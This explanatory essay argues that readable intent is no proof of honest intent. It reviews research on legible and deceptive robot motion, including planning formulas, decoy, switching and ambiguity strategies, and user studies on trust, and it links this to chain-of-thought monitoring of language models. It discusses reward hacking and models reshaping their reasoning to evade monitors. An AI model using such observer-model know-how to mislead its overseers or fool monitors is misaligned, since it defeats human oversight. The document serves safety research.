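# Why readable intent is not proof of honest intent: legible robots, deceptive motion and monitored AI reasoning

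## How observers read intent, and the argument that this can be turned against them

Legibility, in robotics, is the degree to which an agent's behaviour lets an observer infer its goal quickly and confidently. Roboticists mostly treat it as a design goal, because a person who can tell early which cup a robot arm is reaching for can get on with their own part of the task. Many language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write out long stretches of reasoning before they act. People or other programs that can read this reasoning may catch a plan to misbehave before the model carries it out. In both fields, readable intent is attractive because it seems possible to check. But the knowledge an agent needs to make its real intentions plain is much the same knowledge it would need to make false ones plausible. How much this matters depends on how observers infer intent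 from behaviour.

### Reading a goal from a movement

People begin reading intent in infancy. *Sharing the World*, a paper on the social side of consciousness, recounts an experiment by the psychologist Gergely Csibra and colleagues in which nine-month-old infants repeatedly watched a small ball jump over an obstacle to reach a large ball. When the obstacle was removed, the infants were surprised if the small ball kept jumping, even though they had just seen that movement many times, because the jump no longer made sense. Liu and Spelke (2016) describe the assumption behind this reaction as a long-standing proposal about everyday psychology: agents seek to maximise rewards and minimise costs, given what they believe about the world.

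An observer who assumes that people act sensibly towards their goals can work backwards from actions to goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum treated this as inverting a model of planning in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), and developed the idea further in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). The observer has a rough idea of how goals lead to actions, and judges how sensible the observed action would be as a step towards each candidate goal. Goals that make the action sensible then become more probable than they were, and the others less so. A detour is therefore evidence about someone's goal. If a person crossing a car park veers left with nothing in the way, they are probably not heading for the shop on the right.

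An odd movement may be evidence about something other than the goal. *Perceptual teleology*, a study of how expectations of efficiency affect what people see, gives the example of a person who reaches straight for an object despite an obstacle in between. Observers would naturally conclude that the person has not noticed the obstacle. They could revise their beliefs about either the person's goal or what the person has noticed, and the movement alone does not settle which. Csibra and Gergely argue in *'Obsessed with goals'* that such inferences are inverse problems, which observers can solve only by making further assumptions. Efficiency is one of these assumptions, and an agent that has learned which ones its observers make can influence what they conclude.

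### Legibility and predictability

Csibra and Gergely distinguish two directions of inference. An observer who sees someone pour beans into a grinder infers that the person wants coffee (action to goal), while an observer who already knows the person wants coffee expects them to reach for the beans (goal to action). Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, matched each direction with a property of motion. Motion is legible if an observer can infer the correct goal early and with confidence, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

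Predictable and legible motion often coincide, as when a guest reaches straight for the only jar on a table. But if salt and pepper stand side by side, with the pepper on the right, a guest who reaches straight for the pepper moves as expected for someone who wants it, yet for the first half of the movement she could be reaching for the salt. If she first swings her hand out to the right, the host knows at once that she wants the pepper, but finds the movement slightly strange. Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to* (2014) compares the difference to handwriting, which people make readable in a letter to a friend but write with as little effort as possible in their own diary.

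Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction on 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some of them had to stop the video as soon as they knew which object it was. On a score combining speed and correctness, the legible reaches averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, where random guessing would have earned about 2.5. The effect was small. The predictable reaches were also meant to match what people expected, and they did for the dot and the human but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would move, they got five different answers. When the exaggerated detour in a legible reach grew very large, viewers began to suspect that the robot was reaching for neither object.

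The benefit of legible motion is easier to see in a shared task. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a robot. The robot fetched a cup while the person gathered ingredients to match the cup's colour. When the cups stood close together, people worked out the robot's choice in 33% less time if it moved legibly than if it moved predictably. They also tended to say that they would have expected the legible motion, although it was less efficient. People who only watched videos, and had no need to guess the cup, chose the predictable motion as the expected one about 70% of the time. People who benefit from legible motion seem not to always notice that it is a signal.

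### Reasoning traces, training, reward and monitors

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers or acts. This text is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading systems, information moves one way through a stack of layers and can return from later layers to earlier ones only through the text already written. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper whose many co-authors include the roboticist Anca Dragan, concludes that any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning must therefore pass through the trace, which serves as a kind of working memory.

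Training turns a network of arbitrary numbers into a working model by changing those numbers a little at a time. Developers first train the network to predict large amounts of human text, which makes it strongly inclined to use words roughly as people do. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the procedure adjusts the network to make attempts like the better-scoring ones more likely. Nobody writes the resulting habits by hand. The push that scoring exerts on behaviour or text is called optimisation pressure.

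The score is the reward. In the simplest case, it is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. Developers often add other terms. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied several methods that shorten a model's reasoning, one of which subtracts a penalty for every token by which the response misses a target length. For example, with a penalty of 0.001 per token, a correct answer that runs 200 tokens over would earn 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A model can also earn a reward without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests may find a way to pass them without solving the problem.

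A monitor, more often another language model than a person, reads an agent's actions, its reasoning trace or both, and flags signs of misbehaviour. Developers can then block the flagged response, replace it with a safer action or investigate further. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) notes that frontier laboratories already use such monitors. Korbak and colleagues explain that monitoring the trace seemed worth trying because models that exploit a flaw in their task often write there that they are doing so, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack".

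### Monitorability and how to score it

Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell, from the available evidence, what an agent is doing. Following earlier work by Guan and colleagues, Bürger and colleagues sort what a monitor might look for into influence (why the model gave this answer), process (what steps it took) and outcome (whether, for example, the code it produced cheats). Faithfulness is a related concept, the degree to which a reasoning trace reflects how the model actually reaches its decisions, and the two can diverge. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained models to reason briefly, the traces became less useful for predicting the models' answers to related questions in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the answers became less consistent. But monitors could still mostly tell from the shorter traces when something had influenced an answer.

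"Legibility" has more than one meaning in this literature. A robot's reach is legible if an observer can infer the robot's goal from the motion. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) calls a reasoning trace legible if a human can follow it, and measures separately whether the trace contains all the reasoning that leads to the output. A trace can therefore be legible in this second sense and still describe a plan that the model is not carrying out.

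A common score for monitors is g-mean squared, which is the true positive rate (the share of real cases the monitor flags) multiplied by the true negative rate (the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag). A monitor that flags 80 of 100 misbehaving runs and clears 90 of 100 honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, because one of its rates is 0. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues prefer g-mean squared to the more traditional F1 score because F1 ignores true negatives. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models on several mixtures of data and reported peak average scores between 0.39 and 0.64.

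Researchers cannot look up whether a given influence changed a model's answer, so they compute the score by planting one. Lewis-Lim and colleagues add a sentence to a medical exam question saying that most colleagues favour a certain wrong option. They then check whether the model switches to that option and whether a monitor that sees only the trace can detect the influence. The model would have chosen that option some of the time anyway. If it picks the option 60% of the time with the sentence and 20% without it, then on a standard assumption at least (60 − 20)/60, or two thirds, of the picks made with the sentence are due in part to it. Bürger and colleagues use this bound for the positive cases and drop the negative half of the score, because they think such experiments rarely show that an influence was absent.

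A good score also doesn't show whether a monitor will prevent harm. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can be useful where it is easy to ask the model for another attempt, and that most of the risk may lie in cases where the agent is trying to get past the monitor. A score from ordinary runs provides little evidence about how the monitor would perform in those cases.

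### The argument

With these terms in place, the argument against trusting readable intent runs as follows.

1. To be legible on purpose, an agent needs an observer model: a representation, explicit or learned, of how those watching turn its behaviour into beliefs about its goal.
2. An observer model links behaviours to the beliefs they would produce. Some of those beliefs are true and some are false, and the model covers both.
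3. An agent that can use the model to find behaviour that produces a true belief can therefore use it to find behaviour that produces a false one.
4. Which of the two it looks for depends on its objective.
5. So skill at being understood does not show that an agent is using that skill honestly.

One can quibble with the first premise, because a car's indicator makes the driver's intention legible without modelling anyone. But the people who devised the convention did that modelling, and the driver can still mislead by choosing when to signal. An agent that shapes its own behaviour to suit an observer needs a way to predict the observer's reaction. *SLOT-V* (2022), a paper on robot manipulation, notes that earlier planners relied on observer models that engineers wrote by hand, and proposes learning them from data. In a large neural network, the equivalent may be spread through the whole system,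 with no separate part for anyone to inspect.

The argument depends mostly on its second and third premises. Dragan and Srinivasa describe moving from evaluating legible motion to generating it as a step to "I know how to make you believe I am grasping this". That statement can be true even if the arm is not grasping the object. A year later, *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) used the same observer model with a different planning objective to produce motion that misleads. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) also takes its observer model from work on legible motion, and uses it to plan for several observers, with illegible motion as one option. Wagner and Arkin (2011) had approached the problem earlier through game theory, and their algorithm also bases a robot's deceptive action on its model of the individual it is trying to deceive.

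A machine can mislead observers with words as well as movements. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning, treats an explanation as a correction to the user's picture of the machine, and notes that a system could "hijack" the same process to make that picture less accurate. Kambhampati's *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) applies the point to people, whose ability to model other minds lets them both cooperate and lie.

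An observer model that works for honest signalling may not work as well for deception, because it may be accurate only for the behaviour that honest signalling calls for, as with the reaches so exaggerated that viewers stopped believing in either goal. A deceptive agent also has to reach its real goal in the end, often in plain view. A robot that can compute what its motion suggests can also use that ability to avoid misleading people by accident, as Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa point out. One of the planners in the tea study had no observer model and just found some path that avoided collisions. The researchers chose the least legible from a small set of such paths, and one participant said that the robot had "tricked" them.

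The argument supports the weak conclusion that legibility alone is no evidence of honesty, though people sometimes draw a stronger one from it. Suppose an honest agent would look readable and well-meaning 90% of the time, and a deceptive agent with a good model of its observer would too. Then looking that way doesn't change the odds that the agent is honest. If the deceptive agent could manage it only 30% of the time, the same appearance would triple the odds. The observer can't tell from the agent's legibility which case applies.

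The strong conclusion is that developers cannot rely on readability as a safety property when deciding what to deploy. This also requires that deceptive agents could keep up an honest appearance in the cases that matter and that no independent check would expose them. The five steps establish neither premise. They also don't reduce the value of reading a trace that lays out a plan to cheat, even if a clean trace proves little. Korbak and colleagues take roughly this position. They recommend monitoring but warn that where a model does not need to think out loud, monitoring "does not by itself produce strong evidence of safety".

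One objection is that an agent able to deceive may not be disposed to. Nearly every adult can lie, yet people still rely on one another's word. This seems right as far as it goes, and the fourth premise allows for it by making the answer depend on the agent's objective. But evidence about that objective has to come from something other than the agent's readability. Some of it is evidence about ability, since a disposition to reshape its trace matters little if a model cannot do so on demand. OpenAI studies this ability separately, because agents that could reshape or obscure their reasoning when they know of a monitor might make safety evaluations look better than they should. Other evidence would come from comparing a model's conduct when it has and has not learned that someone is watching, checking traces against what the model actually did, and finding out whether its training ever rewarded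 misleading a reader. Scores from ordinary use are less informative here. Emmons and colleagues say their own measure captures default monitorability and cannot replace stress tests against deliberately evasive models.

### By-products and deliberate signals

The first premise is about behaviour that is legible on purpose, so the argument applies directly only to deliberate signals. An agent chooses such a signal, or training favours it, because of its effect on the observer. The swing to the right around the salt is an example. Much readable behaviour is instead a by-product, which reveals intent although nobody selected it for that effect. A guest who reaches for the only cup on the table reveals her goal without thinking about who is watching. By-products may be harder to read, but a stranger who wants to know what a writer really thought will usually prefer a diary to a letter, because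 the diary wasn't written to influence a reader.

Reasoning traces can be candid to some extent because they are not necessarily trained to suit a reader. Korbak and colleagues note that plain reinforcement learning rewards only the answer, so the trace may contain things that would be penalized in the model's outputs, including an intent to misbehave. Reasoning that a user prompts from an ordinary chatbot lacks this advantage, since it is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else the chatbot writes. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) point out that training shapes the trace to help produce a high-reward output, and monitoring then uses it for a different purpose. They would rather train for monitorability directly, which would make the trace more like a message written for the monitor.

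One weakness of by-products is that nothing maintains them. Xiong and colleagues found that training on mathematics raised g-mean squared by up to 0.11 over the first 300 steps, although the training did not target it, and brought no further gain over the next 500. By-products also leave things out without any deceit. Bürger and colleagues gave models a hard diagnostic task that the models could not solve without a trace. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, but the traces almost never mentioned it.

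A reasoning trace that starts as a by-product does not always stay one. The parts of a network that write the trace also write the answers, so training the answers to look good can make the trace look good too. If the people who rate answers can see the reasoning, their preferences about it may also influence later rewards. Korbak and colleagues list both routes, and both can happen without anyone deciding that the trace should please a reader. Whether a particular trace is still a by-product depends on how developers trained the model, which a reader cannot see from the trace.

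## A robot arm that feints towards the wrong bottle

A robot arm is a simpler case than a language model. Its designers can write the observer model as a formula and the objective as a single line, then ask people watching the arm what they think it is about to do. In *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014) planned movements towards one of two possible goals that would make people expect the other. Their extended 2015 version reports seven user studies, including one on repeated deception. The formula they used comes from earlier work on making robots easier to read.

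### From part of a movement to a guess about the goal

Suppose a robot's hand has moved from a point S to a point Q, and an observer who knows the candidate goals wants to judge how probable each one is. By Bayes' rule, a goal's probability is now proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability that a robot with that goal would have moved this way. Dragan and Srinivasa treat this last probability as the share of all possible paths from S to the goal that begin with the movement seen so far, counting likelier paths for more.

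This requires some idea of which paths an observer finds likely. Dragan and Srinivasa express the usual assumption of efficiency as a probability that falls exponentially as the cost of a path rises, so a slightly wasteful path is still possible. Adding up every possible path would be impractical, and they let the cheapest path stand in for each sum. The result is:

P(G | S→Q) = (1/Z) × [exp(−C(S→Q) − V(Q→G)) / exp(−V(S→G))] × P(G)

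The left-hand side is the probability the observer gives to goal G after seeing the robot move from S to Q. On the right, C(S→Q) is the cost of that movement, V(Q→G) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G, and V(S→G) is the lowest possible cost of getting from S to G. P(G) is the probability of G before the robot moved, and Z makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. The function exp(−x) equals 1 when x is 0 and shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 each time x increases by 1.

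Together, the three costs give the extra cost of reaching G through Q rather than by the best route. The larger this extra cost, the less probable G is as the goal.

The motion so far counts equally for every goal the observer considers, so it cancels out of the comparison. The modelled observer's belief therefore depends on where the hand is now, regardless of how it got there. A robot could swing far to the left, come back to the middle and leave this observer exactly as uncertain as before, though a real person would probably remember the swing.

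In their examples, Dragan and Srinivasa use the squared speed of the hand, summed over the movement, as the cost. The movement with the lowest cost is then a straight line at a steady speed. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) applies the same formula but uses the length of the path as the cost, which is easier to calculate by hand.

### One objective for being understood and one for deceiving

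The formula describes what an observer would conclude from a given movement. To plan a movement, the robot also needs a score to maximise. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, built their account of legibility on this kind of goal inference, and the score takes the following form:

Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

This is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal over the whole movement, with a weight f(t) that makes early moments count for more. One common choice of weight is the time remaining, so in a ten-second reach the first instant has a weight of 10 and the moment one second before the end has a weight of 1.

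For deception, Dragan and colleagues keep the observer model and reverse the aim. The robot looks for the path that makes this quantity as small as possible:

∫ P(true goal | path up to t) dt

When there are only two candidate goals, their probabilities always add up to 1, so lowering the probability of the true goal raises the probability of the other by the same amount. A robot that deceives an observer about the right-hand bottle is therefore being legible about the left-hand one, except that the deceptive objective leaves out the extra weight legibility gives to early moments. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* defines illegibility with the same weights as legibility, so the two scores for any path add up to 1.

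The third step of the argument is that a model of the observer can be used to create false beliefs as well as true ones, and here that takes very little engineering. The planner starts with the direct path and repeatedly bends it slightly in whichever direction improves the score. To make it deceive, a programmer only has to change how paths are scored. For a robot arm with seven joints, planning either the direct or the deceptive movement took less than a second.

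The symmetry between legible and deceptive motion is incomplete. Both kinds of path have to end at the robot's true goal, so only the deceptive one has to turn away from the wrong goal at some point.

### A worked example

In a simple example, the path starts at (0, 0), with one goal at (−3, 4) on the left and another at (3, 4) on the right. The cost is the length of the path, and the observer initially thinks the goals are equally likely. Each goal is 5 units from the start in a straight line.

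The robot now moves in a straight line to (−3, 2), a distance of about 3.6 units. The left goal is 2 units directly above it, and the right goal is about 6.3 units away. Reaching the left goal by this route would take 5.6 units, 0.6 more than necessary, while reaching the right goal would take 9.9, or 4.9 more than necessary. The observer compares exp(−0.6), about 0.55, with exp(−4.9), about 0.007. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives the left goal a probability of about 98.7%.

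Up to (−3, 2), an honest robot heading for the left goal and a deceptive robot heading for the right goal move identically, so an observer can't tell them apart by their movement. The honest robot then continues to the left goal, for a total path of about 5.6. The deceptive robot has to cross over to the right goal, which brings its total to about 9.9.

| Path | True goal | Observer's belief in the left goal at height 2 | Total length |
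|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the left goal | Left | 91.9% | 5.0 |
| Out to (−3, 2), then up | Left | 98.7% | 5.6 |
| Out to (−3, 2), then across | Right | 98.7% | 9.9 |
| Up the middle to (0, 2), then across | Either | 50% | 5.6 |

The more convincing the feint, the longer the deceptive path is compared with the honest one. At (−3, 2) the odds in favour of the left goal are about 76 to 1. The deceptive path is about 4.3 units longer than the honest one, and the odds are the exponential of that difference. This relation holds at every point on the plane when the goals start out equally likely. Dragan and colleagues make the same point in general terms: with two goals, the easier it is to be legible, the more energy it takes to deceive.

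The extra distance does not guarantee honesty in the way theories of costly signalling sometimes suggest, because the deceptive robot travels it only after the observer has formed the false belief. At (−3, 2), both robots have travelled 3.6 units. The extra distance does help an observer who knows something about how far the robot can travel. If the battery allows only 8 units, the right goal is already out of reach from (−3, 2), and the observer can trust the signal. Without that knowledge, the observer cannot improve on 98.7%.

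The exact percentage shouldn't be taken too seriously, because it depends on the units. Measuring the same layout in units twice as long halves every cost, and the observer's belief at the same point falls to about 90%. The scale of the cost is an assumption about how strict observers are about efficiency, and only experiments with people can settle it.

### Decoys, switching and ambiguity

In the first of the seven studies, Dragan and colleagues tested how people would make a robot deceive by asking six people from the local community to draw paths for a simple disc-shaped robot in 11 layouts. They drew by placing points on a screen. A senior animation designer, included as an expert, did the same task. All six first drew the path they would normally expect, a straight line like the direct path in the researchers' model, and then drew a deceptive one.

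Six people drew the robot's paths. In 67% of the drawings, they exaggerated its movement towards the wrong goal before turning to the right one. In another 7%, the robot went to the wrong goal first, without exaggeration. Switching, where the robot seems to head for one goal and then the other, accounted for 14%. About 5% of the paths were ambiguous, keeping the robot's goal unclear for as long as possible. The same person often changed strategy between layouts, apparently to try something new. The drawings therefore show that people think of the decoy easily, but they are a poor guide to how many people would choose it.

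Each strategy uses the same observer model but gives the robot a different objective. For a decoy, the robot picks a wrong goal and maximises the probability the model assigns to it throughout the movement. For switching, it alternates between goals on a timetable. In the researchers' version, it promotes the wrong goal in the first and third quarters of the movement and the true goal in the second and fourth. For ambiguity, it keeps the probabilities of the two goals as close as possible.

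With two goals, the decoy objective is identical to the general deceptive one. It makes the observer confident in the wrong goal, while an ambiguous path leaves them about 50% sure of each. In the worked example, the ambiguous path is much shorter than the deceptive one. A robot can go straight up the middle to (0, 2), keeping the observer at 50% until then, and still reach either goal in 5.6 units. The honest detour is the same length, so hiding an intention may take an agent no more movement than showing it.

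With three or more goals, suggesting a decoy is no longer the same as pursuing the general objective, because the robot has to choose which wrong goal to suggest. Some of the six participants suggested one wrong goal, then another, before going to the real one. Dragan and colleagues leave open how to choose the best decoy quickly.

The animator's main solution was to line the robot up with the wrong goal, drive towards it and turn away just before arriving. The planner couldn't reproduce this because it bends a path gradually, which favours smooth curves over sharp turns. It also couldn't reproduce one participant's idea of circling the wrong goal as if hovering over it. Several participants also thought about speed, which the planner treated as fixed. Most wanted the robot to dart to the real goal at the end, and some suggested moving slowly to look undecided.

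### Whether people were fooled

The second study compared four paths for the disc: the planner's decoy, the animator's path, the hovering path and a straight line. Dragan and colleagues recruited 240 people online and kept 234 who passed an attention check. Each person watched one video that was cut off at one of three points, then guessed which goal the robot was heading for and rated their confidence.

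All three deceptive paths misled significantly more people than the straight line, except near the end of the planner's smooth curve. By then the curve had begun to reveal the real target, and 65% of those who saw it at that stage guessed correctly. Overall, the planner's path deceived people about as well as the animator's. The hovering path, drawn by someone with no training in animation, did better than either late in the movement because viewers took longer to see that the robot was leaving.

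A third study, with 313 usable responses from 360 people, compared the planner's three strategies at six points along the robot's path. The decoy was the most deceptive, followed by ambiguity and then switching. The formula had predicted that the decoy would be the most deceptive, but it was less accurate about the other two strategies. Ambiguous motion fooled more people than predicted, and surprisingly many were sure that the robot was "clearly" going to one side when it was moving straight up the middle. Switching fooled fewer people than predicted. Some viewers judged by the robot's latest move and others by the side where it had spent more time. The second method requires remembering the path, which the modelled observer does not do.

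Dragan and colleagues then moved to a real arm with seven joints, reaching for one of two bottles on a table. In the fourth study, 120 people recruited online judged either the deceptive reach or the direct one at three points. The deceptive reach misled significantly more people. Participants' comments suggest that the formula captured part of how they reasoned. One said the first movement to the left would be "an inefficient motion if the robot were reaching for the other bottle".

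Some viewers still believed the arm was reaching for the decoy after it had started moving away. One thought the robot was only adjusting the angle of its hand. A few guessed the true goal from the beginning, but because of mistaken ideas about how the arm's joints worked. A correct guess therefore doesn't always mean the viewer saw through the deception.

In the fifth study, which returned to human demonstrators, six people reached deceptively for objects on a table while a motion capture system recorded their arms. Three exaggerated their reach towards the wrong object and turned away just before touching it, much as the robot had. One lined up a hand with the wrong object first, another used mainly the torso, and the last reached for the wrong object in the ordinary way. This last person said that an exaggerated reach would make an opponent in a game suspicious. That is a good objection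 to the decoy strategy in general, since people in the online studies had no particular reason to expect a trick.

### What happened to trust

In the sixth study, 12 people played a game against the robot in person. The robot reached for one of two bottles, and the player tried to work out which one and take it first. In two practice rounds, the robot reached directly, once for each bottle. The researchers then moved the bottles slightly, and in the third round the robot feinted. Players rated the robot on seven-point scales before and after the feint.

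Players' ratings of the robot as an adversary went up and their trust in it went down. Both changes remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing several ratings at once. Players also found the robot more engaging, but that result was no longer significant after the correction. Their ratings of its intelligence rose by 0.75 points on average, but that increase could have been due to chance.

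Seven of the 12 players thought that the robot had meant to deceive them. Of the other five, two assumed that a programmer had designed the misleading movement by hand, and three thought the arm had to move that way, for example because "it had to stretch its arm out". Those three believed this even though they had just watched the robot signal one bottle and take the other, in a game where it had good reason to mislead them. An observer may learn very little from a single exposed deception if an innocent explanation is available.

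Trust seemed to fall further among those who saw the deception as intentional, but Dragan and colleagues call this comparison very preliminary because it splits a group of 12 in two. Several players said the robot had kept to the rules, but they trusted it less because they now knew it could trick them. One player kept trusting it, saying it had done nothing wrong.

A larger experiment found a similar pattern outside a competitive game. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) recruited 91 people to take an imitation ice cream cone from a robot arm, though the equipment failed for one of them. Everyone experienced one plain handover and one in which the robot kept whisking the cone away, as some street vendors do for show. The researchers did not mention deception beforehand. People found the teasing version more enjoyable and engaging, but they felt less safe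 and rated the robot as less reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent.

The loss of trust was about the same whether the teasing was short or long, and people who got hold of the cone felt no safer than those who didn't. So the fall in trust in the 12-person game was probably not a fluke of its small sample. But the ice cream robot misleads people about where the cone will go next rather than about the robot's final goal, and each person met it only once, in a laboratory.

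### Deceiving the same person repeatedly

A decoy works best on someone who expects honesty. If a robot always points to the wrong one of two bottles, a player will soon learn to choose the other. Dragan and colleagues describe this as a game. In each round the robot conveys either its true goal or the wrong one, and the person either believes the signal or chooses the opposite. The person gains 1 point for a correct guess and loses 1 for a wrong one, and the robot's score is the reverse.

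| | Robot signals the true goal | Robot signals the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Person believes the signal | Person 1, robot −1 | Person −1, robot 1 |
| Person does the opposite | Person −1, robot 1 | Person 1, robot −1 |

Suppose the robot lies in 80% of rounds. A person who always does the opposite of what it suggests is right 80% of the time and averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per round. If the robot lies in only 20% of rounds, a person who always believes it also averages 0.6. The person can exploit any departure from an even split. When the robot lies exactly half the time, believing and disbelieving both average 0, and no policy does better.

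A robot that always misleads is thus as informative as one that is always honest, once the observer has caught on. A signal becomes useless when it is sometimes honest and sometimes dishonest, and the observer cannot tell which. Someone who knew that the robot in the worked example pointed to the wrong goal half the time would be only 50% confident of its goal on seeing it at (−3, 2), not 98.7%. The formula gives 98.7% because it models an observer who assumes that the robot is trying to reach a goal efficiently and is not taking observers into account.

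The seventh study tested this over six rounds. The 51 usable participants, out of 60, were divided among three robot strategies. In each round people saw the first half of the movement, guessed the goal and then watched the rest, so they learned whether they had been right. One robot always used the decoy and one always moved ambiguously. The third used the decoy in the first round, when nobody expected it, then chose at random between a decoy and a legible movement in each later round.

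In the first round, the decoy fooled everyone, while ambiguous motion fooled about 40%. By the sixth round, the constant decoy had lost much of its effect, and ambiguous motion fooled significantly more people. The mixed strategy produced the most wrong answers overall. After seeing that robot signal honestly, people tended to keep believing it, so its next deceptive motion worked.

Six rounds were too few to show how the mixed strategy would perform in the long run. The robot's motion was deceptive in four of the six, so anyone who always believed it would have been wrong two thirds of the time. Part of the strategy's lead came from players who had not yet adjusted. Dragan and colleagues expected that over many more rounds the mixed and ambiguous strategies would become indistinguishable, with people guessing correctly about half the time. Mixing would then still keep people from reading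 the robot's goal, but it would no longer make them confident in the wrong one.

In *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception*, Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2019) criticised this study for using six fixed movements and for asking for a single guess at the midpoint, which people would get right half the time by luck. They had 60 students watch a simulated robot for 20 rounds and move a slider continuously between the two targets. The robot could use a decoy, switching, ambiguous motion or a direct path, and could also add a late turn back to the other target. Ayub and colleagues included the direct path because they thought people who had seen feints would begin to distrust an honest reach too.

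For half of the students, the computer chose among these strategies at random. For the other half, it made recently used strategies less likely, to avoid noticeable repeats. The two groups did about equally well for four rounds. After that, only the students facing random choices improved. The other group's average error stayed near 0.5, on a scale where 0 means pointing at the true target throughout and 1 means pointing at the wrong one. That is about the same as leaving the slider in the middle, which fits the prediction of the game. On average, this group rated trust at 2.2 out of 7 and entertainment at 6.1.

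In both studies the people learned while the robot followed a policy fixed in advance. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness when the observer was a neural network. Planners designed for an unchanging observer lost their effect as the network learned from earlier rounds.

### Where the observer model stops working

All of this relies on the formula predicting what people will believe, which it does only within limits, and one of those limits is how far the robot exaggerates. In the worked example, moving out to (−10, 2) would raise the modelled observer's belief in the left goal from 98.7% to 99.7%, although the goal is at −3 and the complete path would be about 17.5 units long. The modelled observer considers only two goals, so it divides all its belief between them however wildly the robot moves. Dragan and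 Srinivasa proved that with two goals and their squared-speed cost, a little more exaggeration always raises the legibility score, so a planner that only maximises the score will never stop exaggerating.

Dragan and Srinivasa's remedy, introduced in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), is to cap the cost of the whole path. The robot moves as legibly as it can within that limit. They call the set of paths within the limit a trust region because the observer model can be trusted only there. To choose the limit, they showed 297 people reaches planned under seven different caps. Legibility rose until the cap reached 40 and then levelled off. It didn't fall significantly even at 320, which surprised them.

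When the researchers looked at individual responses, they found that people watching the most exaggerated reach tended to answer either almost immediately or only near the end. The measure didn't capture what happened in between, so they stopped the video halfway for another 90 people. At that point, viewers were more confident and more often right with a cap of 40 than with a cap of 320. The higher cap made them suspect that the robot was reaching for neither object.

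The same limit presumably applies to a decoy, which also exaggerates towards a goal, so a deceptive robot cannot keep making itself more convincing indefinitely. A person who considers that the robot may be heading for neither goal, or may be up to something, is harder to fool than the formula suggests. But the limit doesn't separate honest robots from deceptive ones, because both have to stay within the range of movements that people find believable, and within that range they can look the same.

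The formula also assumes that the observer sees everything. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that a swing to the right is obvious from above but may be barely visible to someone sitting beside the robot. Their planner projects the path onto the flat image that the person sees and calculates legibility there. From the side, the farther of two bottles appears higher, so the planner exaggerates the motion upwards instead of sideways.

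The researchers tested this by collecting 278 responses to a simulated arm seen from two angles. People identified the goal 20% of the time when the planner assumed an all-seeing observer, and 44% of the time when it took their viewpoint into account. If they were choosing between two bottles, as in the paper's other examples, both figures are worse than guessing. An arm planned to be as clear as possible misled most viewers, though nobody intended to deceive them.

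Objects that block the view create a similar problem. Changes to the robot's path cannot affect what the observer thinks while the robot is hidden, so the planner exaggerates the motion where the observer can see it and takes a more direct path behind the obstacle. In an experiment with 94 usable responses, people identified the goal more readily when the planner accounted for the blocked view, for instance by steering the robot past a gap where they could glimpse it.

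Nikolaidis and colleagues note that the same calculation could help a robot deceive. The robot could use it to hide, but that would only leave an observer uncertain. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* reports that a robot can sometimes conceal its goal better by making misleading movements in view of a hostile observer than by staying out of sight.

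## Planners that can disclose a goal or conceal it

Researchers have built planners for delivery trucks, kitchen robots and simulated convoys that can either disclose a goal or conceal it. Switching between the two often takes as small a change as it did for the robot arm, whose planner relied on a formula that its designers wrote for one kind of movement. The ability to mislead therefore doesn't come only from that formula, and the argument may also apply to agents that learn their behaviour or plan in other ways.

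### Sharing and hiding without a model of the observer

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained a simulated agent called Alice, who knows which of two goals carries a reward in each round. A second agent, Bob, has to work out the goal by watching her. Alice learns alone and never meets Bob during training. She maximises:

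expected reward + β × I

I is the information her actions carry about her goal. To calculate it, the training procedure compares how Alice acts when she has a particular goal with her habit, which is how she acts on average across all goals:

I = average of Σ P(action | goal, position) × log₂ [P(action | goal, position) / P(action | position)]

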